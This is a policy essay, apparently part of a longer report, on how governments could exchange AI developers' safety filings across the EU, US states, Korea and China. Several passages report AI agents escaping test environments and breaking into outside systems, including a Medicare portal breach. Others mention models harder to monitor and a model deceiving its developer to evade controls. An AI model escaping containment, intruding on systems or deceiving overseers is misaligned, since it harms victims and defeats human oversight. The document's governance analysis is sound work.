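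Developers send all these documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure transfer platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list five kinds of submission: notifications, requests for reassessment, incident reports, the frameworks and model reports under the Code, and explanations from companies that have not signed the Code. A single channel with a template for notifications is a useful start for an exchange because officials would not have to gather the documents from several agencies.

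Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports have to describe the chain of events, its root cause, and what the company has done to correct it.

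### How well the European filings have worked

The AI Office could do little about a missing or thin report until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to request documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office used one set of requests to ask developers about model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had still not published summaries of their training data a year after the duties began, and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office.

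During the summer, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that both companies had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said the Commission lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

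On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A good reporting form would include all these questions from the start. If the AI Office had been forwarding its incident file to other governments, they would have received the same incomplete account.

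It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the agents were running in tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could nonetheless amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They expected formal proceedings in December or January, while the Commission said only that it had requested information and was studying the replies. If the narrower reading prevails, the best-informed regulator will have no right to reports on models that companies have yet to release.

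The European filings would pose another difficulty for an exchange modelled on tax reporting. The European Union holds the best set of reports, but it would be the home regulator for very few of the developers that file them, because most developers above the European threshold have parent companies in the United States.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. A large frontier developer must post a framework on its website that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and works with outside experts. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results, and says how much outside evaluators were involved. Foreign governments can already read these documents, so an exchange could add little except a common format and alerts when new ones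 appear.

Developers privately report two kinds of information to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another schedule agreed with the Office. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

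The internal-use summaries would probably be the California filing most useful to another government, because outsiders have almost no other way to learn about models that a company has not released. However, they only summarize assessments and need not include the underlying test results. California also uses training compute to decide who must report, but doesn't require developers to report the figure. A developer that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have to show the AI Office that it had crossed the European threshold, but could comply with SB 53 without telling California how much compute it used.

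The penalties differ even more than the contents of the reports. A developer that breaks California's reporting rules, or fails to follow its own framework, risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require much the same documents as California but allow only 72 hours to report an incident. New York also requires a more detailed framework. In Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file, which it must renew every year. From 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor each year to check that it has followed the required procedures. The audit does not cover whether the model is safe. The developer must publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to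 the state.

All three states count far fewer events as incidents than the European Code does. California counts only deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

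By these definitions, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach to California. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so a duty to report would have depended on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI. In a European health system, the same event might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 29 days after its security team had documented the breach. Australia could have waited just as long under an exchange that passed on only what California collects.

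### The federal rule that never took effect

The United States once came close to a national filing that would have suited an exchange rather well. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, better known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), covered two activities:

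- training a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, building or possessing a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second and whose machines were linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second.

A cluster just above the second threshold, running at 35 percent of its top speed, would need about 33 days to perform 10^26 operations. The Bureau would therefore have known about machines that could train a covered model within weeks, regardless of who owned them. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

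Each company would have emailed the Bureau a short notification every quarter, covering its plans for the next six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would have included any training run planned before 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions and given the company 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct any incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

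The questions had to cover current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights (the parameters needed to run the model), and how the company protected them. They also had to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. The Bureau was interested in whether a model could help non-experts obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

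A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop, similar to the nil declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies had reported, that would have been about 330 hours each, which is little work for firms that spend billions on training.

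The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President gather information about industries important to national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the reports as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence. This defence basis made it easy for the government to demand the information, but would have made sending it abroad awkward.

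AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the Bureau had finalized the rule, and the proposal lost its mandate. The power to survey industry comes from the Defense Production Act, not the order, so a later administration could try again if Congress keeps the Act in force.

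No federal filing appears to have replaced it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could help an exchange by giving foreign regulators one American counterpart instead of three states. It could also leave them with less information if it removed California's internal-use summaries without replacing them. Congress may take a different view after the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reports that worries about AI and data centres contributed to the result, and that the EU hopes the new Congress will be more open to a global agreement.

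### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above the compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative to deal with the ministry. The fine for ignoring a corrective order is at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year. A partner regulator might learn from a Korean filing how a company manages its risks, but the Act does not require developers to submit a standard set of test results.

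China's filing system is the oldest of those discussed here and the least like the others. According to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), it began in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms and expanded to generative AI over the next two years. The rules cover services that generate new content or could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten days of launching such a service, the provider files its name, the area in which the algorithm operates and a self-assessment.

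The filing is compulsory and covers many more companies than any Western law, but it was designed mainly to manage how algorithms affect public opinion. It has no threshold for training compute and does not focus on whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. It also applies to services for the public in China, so a powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally can stay outside the system. China could send partners thousands of these filings, and they still would not know how its most capable models compare with American ones.

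### What companies share voluntarily

Some governments learn more by testing models than by reading about them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. Under these agreements, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published their findings. Both governments therefore had the same results for each model, produced by their own staff.

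This is better evidence than a developer's account of its own tests, but governments have no right to it, so a company can decide which of them see a model early. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, but they had not yet discussed access. The British AI Security Institute was the only public body that had been able to test Mythos directly. Governments that get early access may also have promised not to pass on what they find.

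By contrast, reports under the Hiroshima reporting framework are open to anyone but contain little detail. The framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD opened it in February 2025 and that year published answers from the first 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and NEC. The questionnaire covers how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and invests in safety research.

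The Hiroshima framework would be useful to an exchange mainly because companies from several countries have already answered the same questions for an international body. But the answers describe general practices in free text and don't have to include any model's training compute or test scores. A reader may learn that two companies test for hacking skills without learning which company's model is better at hacking. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, and companies face no penalty for not taking part.

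### What a model registry would add

McKernon and colleagues propose a national registry that would fill many of these gaps. A developer would register each qualifying model before giving the public access, and would check and update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the developer's identity and the model's size, training compute, amount and type of training data, general architecture, security measures and evaluations. McKernon and colleagues consider existing tests too immature for governments to prescribe particular ones yet, so developers would share the methods and results of whatever tests they had run.

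The proposal is unusually specific about accuracy. It would require reported training compute to be within 10 percent of an independent assessment, the parameter count within 10 percent of the true value, and the amount of training data within 5 percent. A reported 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would then mean roughly 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^26, a much narrower range than the European guidelines allow.

It also addresses what counts as a new model. A developer could register related versions as a family and file a full entry only when one exceeded the most capable earlier version by a set margin, for instance 20 percent in size, compute or data. If the most capable earlier version took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a successor that took 1.3 × 10^26 would need only its name added, while one that took 1.4 × 10^26 would need a full entry. A version that crossed a set score on a test for a dangerous skill would also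 need a full entry. This exception is necessary because a developer can make a model much more capable without making it 20 percent larger.

McKernon and colleagues ask for less information about hardware than Mulani and Whittlestone did in their proposal for the British government. They would record the total capacity of the clusters that trained and ran a model and the name of any cloud company involved. They would leave out the location of data centres, because a leak could help saboteurs or spies and the loss to policymakers seems small. The case for leaving out locations is stronger when governments exchange reports, because each additional recipient could also leak them.

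The proposal's main weakness is that it sets the deadline for registration at public release. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before then, through theft or loss of control during testing, but they chose the later deadline to keep the burden light. The incidents of 2026 make that choice harder to defend, since the agent in the Medicare breach might never have been registered.

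They also suggest that states could recognise one another's registrations, so that a developer registered in one country would not have to register in another. This would save companies work, but the second country would get no information unless the first passed on the registration. Mutual recognition therefore works well alongside automatic exchange, which would provide that information.

### Fields for a common report

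The table below combines the registry proposal with the existing filings. The grouping into facts, estimates and judgements is inferred from the differences between them, and no law uses it.

| Field | Kind | Who collects it now | Do the definitions match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and contact details | Fact | EU, Illinois, China | Mostly |
| Model's name and release date | Fact | EU model reports; public reports in the US states | Partly; the line between a new model and an update varies |
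| Capacity of training clusters and name of cloud provider | Fact | No routine filing; the 2024 US rule would have covered large clusters | No common definition |
| Number of parameters | Fact | EU technical documentation, on request | No; some counts include only active parameters |
| Training compute | Estimate | EU notification and technical documentation | No; regulators include different stages of training |
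| Amount of training data | Estimate | EU technical documentation, on request | No common unit or rule for repeated data |
| Results of capability evaluations | Estimate | EU model reports; public summaries in the US states | No; developers choose many of the tests |
| Incidents | Fact, with a judgement of severity | EU, California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | No; types of harm and deadlines differ |
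| Security measures | Fact, with a judgement of adequacy | EU and US state frameworks | Partly |
| Risk from internal use | Judgement | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Similar in the three states |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement | EU model reports | No common standard |

Facts are the easiest to exchange, but even a count needs a definition. Two developers with the same model design could truthfully report a trillion parameters and 50 billion, if the first counted all parameters and the second counted only those active at a given moment. McKernon and colleagues would ask for both numbers, which removes the ambiguity with little extra work for the developer.

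An estimate is of little use to a foreign regulator who doesn't know how it was made. For compute, the form would need to list the training stages included in the figure, give the possible size of the error, and set a rule for counting operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, and the 2024 US rule counted this as two operations. A regulator that counted it as one would get half the total for the same training run, though the two figures could look equally precise.

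Test results belong with the estimates because they depend on the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Two developers with equally capable models could report very different scores if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed a hundred. The common form should therefore include those conditions next to each score, even if governments never agree on a single test.

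Judgements are the hardest part to standardise, and the existing laws do not all cover the same dangers. The European Code and the American state laws both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the Code covers harmful manipulation, and only the state laws cover murder, assault, extortion and theft by an AI system acting on its own. A model that is very good at manipulating voters could therefore be a serious concern in a European report and not appear in a Californian one.

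A form that reduced such assessments to "high", "medium" or "low" would hide these differences. Governments could exchange the developer's full reasoning, but that would reveal more about the model and its weak points. Under a more cautious design, governments would automatically exchange the facts and estimates, along with which risks the developer had assessed and against which standard. They would share the full reasoning only in response to a specific request.

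## How a report would reach other states

A common form is of little use until governments agree which regulator collects it and how the others get copies. Neither is obvious for AI developers, whose owners, engineers, machines and customers are often in different countries.

### Which state is home

A hypothetical developer might have its parent company in Canada, most of its researchers in London, its training runs in Norway and Texas, and its largest group of users in India. Five governments could claim its report. The developer would have to fill in five forms if they all did, but there would be no report to exchange if each government left the job to the others.

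The choice of home state could depend on any of these connections:

| Home is the state with | In the example | How the developer could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The ultimate parent company | Canada | Put a new holding company above the old one |
| The largest share of training compute | Norway or the United States, depending on the model | Rent chips elsewhere for the next run |
| Most of the research staff | The UK | Move or replace hundreds of people |
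| Users | India and every other country where people use the models | Withdraw from the market |

Tax authorities go by the parent company's country, so a whole group has one home country wherever its next training run takes place. But a company can move its parent to another country on paper. Medtronic, an American maker of medical devices, became an Irish company in 2015 by buying a smaller Irish one, and kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota. An AI developer could do the same without moving its researchers or chips. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* that developers might relocate to the countries with the weakest safety standards, and hopes that shared standards would make such "regulatory havens" less likely.

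A rule based on the place of training would give the report to the authority that can visit the data centre and question the compute provider. However, a developer that rents its chips could change its home state with each contract, and a run split equally among four countries would have no obvious home state.

Research staff are much harder to move, and they can also explain a strange test result. For Google DeepMind, this rule and the parent rule would send the report to different countries, because the company has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American group. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security*, which is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, gives Britain's AI Security Institute priority access to the company's models. Under the parent rule, Britain would have to rely on that voluntary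 promise or wait for an American regulator to send the report.

Several laws already apply to developers based on where their users are. The European rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use. Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by moving. But it has a home state in every market, which recreates the duplicate filings that an exchange should avoid. The rule also gives no home state for a model that a company uses only internally, because the model has no outside users.

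A reasonable compromise would be for a developer to file in its parent's state by default, and in the state with most of its research staff if the parent's state has no filing law or the parent has little more than a registered address there. No law or proposal discussed here contains this rule. Under it, the invented developer would file in Canada. If its parent moved to a state without a filing law, the developer would file in Britain instead.

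Regulators would also need to know who owns each developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an engrossed text that predates the signed law, requires large developers to give their principal place of business. If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it.

The agreement should also specify when a move takes effect. If a developer starts a training run in March and moves its parent company to another state in June, its home state in March could stay responsible for the report on that model. Otherwise a developer could time its move so that the new regulator takes over without the records that the old one holds but no longer has authority to act on.

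### Four routes between governments

After receiving the report, the home regulator could send it to partners under separate bilateral agreements or under a shared agreement that takes effect separately for each pair of states, as in tax. It could instead publish the report or send it to a central body that redistributes it. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that 22 countries took part in an online leaders' meeting on frontier AI safety in October 2026. An exchange among n states has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so an exchange among 22 would have 231.

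| | Bilateral agreements | Shared agreement, activated in pairs | Central body | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An agreement for each pair, and a power in national law to disclose confidential filings | One agreement, and the same power | A founding treaty or memorandum, and a power to send filings to the body | A duty or permission to publish in the home state |
| Links for 22 states | Up to 231 | 22 signatures, then up to 231 active pairs | 22 | None between governments |
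| What could stop it for everyone | No shared institution to fail | A fault in a common transmission system | A security breach, lost funding or pressure from the host state | An outage, unless others keep copies |
| Who can be left out | Any state without a willing partner | Any state that others do not list | Any state the members refuse to admit | Nobody |

The formula overstates how many bilateral agreements AI reporting would need. Epoch AI's list, at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, includes developers from four home states. If four of the 22 states had frontier developers, the other 18 would have no reports to send one another. The 153 pairs among those 18 would need no agreement, which leaves 78 pairs that would. If only one state had frontier developers, 21 agreements would be enough.

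A bigger drawback is that the home state of the leading developers would negotiate with each partner separately. It could give one ally full test results, offer another only compute figures, and refuse a third because of a trade dispute. Partners might then hold different versions of the same report.

Regulators in other fields already use bilateral agreements. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) cites memoranda between the American and British nuclear regulators and between European and British financial regulators. Two rivals may also accept a narrow bilateral channel even if they would not join a wider exchange. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but the Treasury Secretary did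 not explain how this would work.

A shared agreement would set the form, timetable and confidentiality rules, and each state would still choose its partners. A new member would sign once instead of negotiating 22 separate agreements. Tax authorities were able to build their agreement on a convention that already let them exchange confidential files. AI regulators appear to have no such convention, so governments would first have to write one or change their own disclosure laws.

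With a central body, each home regulator sends its reports to one place. The International Data Hub does this for banks. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment by the think tank IAPS on the abandoned American rule, suggests a similar arrangement within one country. The Bureau of Industry and Security could become a clearing house that sorts developers' reports before passing them on. Officials could tag groups of reports on a particular issue for particular recipients over a set period, instead of deciding on each report separately.

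A break-in at a central body could expose every developer's report at once, but the other confidential routes aren't necessarily safer. If the United States sends the same report to 21 partners, a thief can target the worst-protected copy. A central body that let members read reports without downloading them would leave fewer copies to steal.

*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023) describes a lighter design, in which national AI offices keep their own registers but use a common data model. Each office gives every operator it registers an identifier and shares key information with the other offices. The identifiers would be useful even in an exchange between two states, because a company can sell one model under several names or keep the name after changing the model.

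If most frontier developers have American parent companies, all the confidential routes depend on one American regulator for nearly every useful report. Even an exchange with 231 working links would lose most of its content if that regulator stopped sending them.

A public register avoids this dependence, at least for information already published, because anyone can copy it. In the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, several governments and companies promised to work towards a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Its standard format would let readers compare models. The declaration isn't binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese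 governments had not signed.

Criminals and rival developers can also read a published register, so it has to leave out what they could use, which can be a lot. California's law, for example, lets developers redact whatever they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, as long as they describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

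Different parts of the form need different routes. A public register could carry developers' names, release dates and perhaps compute in ranges, which would give some information to states left out of the confidential exchange. The shared agreement looks like the best basis for the rest, since it keeps the form the same for all partners without forcing any state to trust all the others. The states could later add a central body, as the bank supervisors added the Hub after years of sharing tables informally.

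### Who may send filings abroad now

Every route except the public register requires officials to show a company's confidential file to foreigners, and most officials need legal permission to do that.

The European Union has the clearest permission to share reports. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if an arrangement with those regulators guarantees adequate confidentiality. The exchange must also comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. Article 78 does not require sharing, so partners could not insist on a report without a further agreement.

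A developer might use the word "necessary" to challenge automatic exchange, arguing that the Commission has to decide in each case whether Australia needs a particular report. The Commission could reply that regular reports are necessary because a foreign regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. A confidentiality arrangement that listed the fields and purposes in advance would strengthen the Commission's argument, though a court might have to decide.

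Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, authorities should protect trade secrets, intellectual property and national security. A commentary from Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes the Act for not properly distinguishing between publishing a secret and showing it to a regulator in confidence. The distinction matters here because a company would have a much stronger objection to publication than to a secure transfer between two regulators both bound by confidentiality.

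Even inside the EU, national authorities don't automatically receive information about models. Under *Article 75, EU AI Act*, an authority that is investigating a high-risk AI system and can't get information about the underlying model may send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If a partner outside the EU received every model report on a schedule, it would be better informed about models than member states' own regulators, which those states might find hard to accept.

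The American states have much narrower powers. Under the copy of California's SB 53 in AGORA, officials may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Illinois text lists almost the same recipients. Neither text expressly allows officials to send filings abroad, and neither includes summaries of risks from internal use among the documents they may pass on.

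New York's law is more open to sharing. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, the office that receives filings has discretion to pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". It may consider the severity of an incident, the need to coordinate with other agencies, and risks to trade secrets and national security. The section does not explicitly include or exclude foreign governments.

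This may be the most promising opening in American law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' core requirements as substantially the same, so a foreign regulator with access to New York's file would have little need for the other two states' files. But a court could decide that "governmental entities" means only American ones. The US Constitution also bars a state from making an agreement with a foreign power without Congress's consent, though states often sign non-binding memoranda with foreign governments. New York would therefore take less legal risk by forwarding a single report than by promising to send one every quarter.

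Reports that New York's office passes on are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, but that exemption would not apply abroad. If the office sent a summary to the Australian government, Australian law would determine whether a journalist could obtain it.

The US federal government currently has no routine filing to send, since nothing appears to have replaced the 2024 proposal. If Congress creates one, the law should explicitly authorise sharing it with foreign governments. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authorisation, and few officials would want to rely on a vague reference to international cooperation.

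### What the institutes' memoranda allow

National AI institutes already have agreements to share information. The American and British institutes signed one in April 2024 (US Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*). A month later in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of institutes that would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*).

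These agreements mostly cover methods and expertise. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, signed with Britain in September 2025, the two governments say their institutes will work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, keeps cooperation within existing national law and doesn't mention companies' filings, so it gives officials no new authority to send confidential reports abroad.

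The Medicare breach shows how little such a memorandum may help. The Australian Government published its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* on 25 May 2026, 25 days before OpenAI's agent broke into the portal. Australia and Britain had agreed to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, but OpenAI is an American company, and Australia was still setting up its institute. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the British institute has similar agreements with bodies in other major economies. A British official might have heard a rumour through these contacts and passed it on, but no one had a duty to do so.

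Thurnherr explains that the institutes limit what they share because most of what they know about unreleased models comes from companies that cooperate voluntarily, and a company that sees its results circulating too widely may stop providing them. She proposes that the British and American institutes share testing standards and definitions of incidents with the whole network by default, and decide case by case whether to share test results on released models. They would withhold results on models awaiting release and companies' technical secrets by default, though they might share some of these with trusted allies. A government that wants to prepare for a new model therefore has little chance of getting the results in time through the network.

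Thurnherr acknowledges that her argument is weaker once a law compels companies to report. A developer that dislikes the recipients can't easily refuse a mandatory filing, as it could an invitation to share its test results, but it can still make the report less detailed.

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026 and plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain: UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* says they will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate. These channels would suit an urgent warning, but they would leave out almost every state outside the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Britain has also gone directly to developers. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*,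 which is voluntary, raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute.

### How soon a report would arrive

The tax timetable would be far too slow. A developer that completed a training run in March 2027, and whose financial year ended in December, would have until the end of 2028 to file. Its home regulator would then have until the end of March 2029 to pass the report on, or until the end of June in the first year of the exchange. By Epoch AI's count, the median time between changes in the leading model has been about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times between the training run and the day the report arrived.

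Shorter deadlines would give partner governments much earlier notice. Under the 2024 American proposal, a developer's quarterly notice due on 15 October 2026 would have included a training run planned for March 2027. If the home regulator forwarded such notices within 30 days, its partners would know about the run by mid-November 2026, more than two years earlier than under the tax timetable.

IAPS warned the Bureau that a quarterly schedule would not capture sudden breakthroughs, and recommended letting officials request extra reports between the regular dates. Otherwise, a model's new ability to break into hospital networks could go unreported for almost three months if it emerged in the week after a filing.

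An exchange could therefore combine short notices, which certain events would trigger, with a full report every quarter. For the run of March 2027, assuming that it lasts three months and the company releases the model in September, the sequence might be:

1. In February, the developer tells its home regulator how much compute it plans to use.
2. In June, it reports the actual compute and the first test results, before its staff start using the model widely.
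3. In August, a month before release, it updates the test results and describes the safeguards.
4. In October, the quarterly report corrects earlier figures and confirms that the developer has left nothing out.

The home regulator would forward each notice within a week. The one-week limit is illustrative, but the notices before training and before release follow Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal.

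Incident reports need a shorter deadline. New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. If the home regulator then had another 72 hours to alert the affected country, Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach by 18 August, six days after OpenAI's security team documented it and 23 days before the company wrote to Services Australia. This assumes that the law would have counted the breach as a reportable incident, and California's law probably would not have.

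The home regulator can't verify a test result in a week, so fast notices would give partners figures that might be wrong. The exchange could mark early notices as unchecked and replace them with checked figures in the quarterly report. Developers might also report every minor change to protect themselves, and a partner regulator with three AI specialists might then stop reading the notices. A short list of triggers would limit over-reporting, but it would miss events that nobody thought to include.

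The quarterly report would be worth keeping even if the notices worked well. Like a nil declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would let partners check whether three months without notices meant there had been nothing to report.

Governments have so far shown more interest in incident notices than in regular reports. At the October leaders' meeting, Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for interested countries to agree on common incident categories and test ways to exchange the information securely. CNA reports that he wanted small groups of countries to start with practical tools before building an elaborate new institution. The pilot would create the contacts, definitions and secure connections that a fuller exchange needs, and incidents give governments an immediate reason to set them up. Singapore would not learn from the pilot how much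 compute a new model took or how well it hacks.

### When the home state does not share

A developer's home state might have no law requiring reports, or might collect them without sharing them with other states. In tax reporting, other states can then ask a corporate group's local subsidiary for the group's report. An AI agreement could borrow this backup filing system, but the system would need several changes.

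The tax version works because a large multinational usually has a subsidiary in each country where it does much business. But an AI developer can serve millions of people in a country without an office there. South Korea requires large foreign companies without a local office to appoint a representative, and other states could make that representative responsible for the report. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download may have neither an office nor paying customers in the country, so a regulator there would have little leverage over it.

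A local office may also lack the information. Sales staff in Seoul are unlikely to have the results of a hacking test in California, and the parent company might refuse to share those results or need its government's permission. China's Data Security Law, for example, requires official approval before a company gives data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies. A developer could then be fined in one country for withholding a report and penalized in another for handing it over.

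Backup filing would also bring back duplicate reports unless developers could choose a single substitute recipient, as multinational groups can. The European AI Office is the obvious candidate for American developers, because it already receives model reports from several of them. If the United States stayed out of the exchange, Australia, Canada and Japan could agree to accept the report a developer files in Brussels, and the Commission could send them copies under Article 78 once it had confidentiality arrangements with them. This is an inference from the two sets of rules, and no government is known to have proposed it. The copies would contain only what the European rules cover, so models that companies keep for internal use might still be missing.

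A more basic objection is that backup filing extends one country's law into another. If Australia orders a company to report on a model that Americans trained in Texas, it is regulating work done under US jurisdiction. The United States could see this as an attempt to obtain through a subsidiary information the US government had refused to share, and could respond with tariffs or a law forbidding its companies to comply.

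Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) summarised an expert meeting on British legislation in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. They advised Britain to cover foreign developers without asserting too much power abroad. They said it should rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. They also suggested limiting the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

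That test would also suit backup filing. A state could demand the report only if people there use the model or its capabilities could plausibly cause serious harm there, and only after asking the home regulator and getting no adequate answer. The demand would then rest on a connection with the state's territory. American complaints would be somewhat awkward, since Illinois will require reports from a Paris laboratory whose models people use in Chicago, though the federal government could reply that it didn't write the Illinois law.

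If any state could demand a full report from any developer with local users, an authoritarian government could ask an American company which of its models is best at finding software flaws. The agreement could limit backup filing to members that meet its confidentiality conditions, but it couldn't stop a non-member from passing its own law requiring these reports.

A developer's willingness to comply would also depend on the size of the market. A developer that earns a large share of its revenue in the EU will probably comply, but it might leave a country of five million people rather than hand over its test results. Small states would have a better chance of getting the report if they invoked backup filing together and named the same substitute regulator. The developer would then have to choose between filing one report and losing all of those markets.

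## Who could see the reports and use them

Each partner that receives a report could leak it or use it for something other than safety, so governments would have to agree on who may read each part and what they may do with it.

### What a leak could do

At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage AI risks, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share details they couldn't publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) applies this rough rule to eight kinds of information a company could share before a training run.

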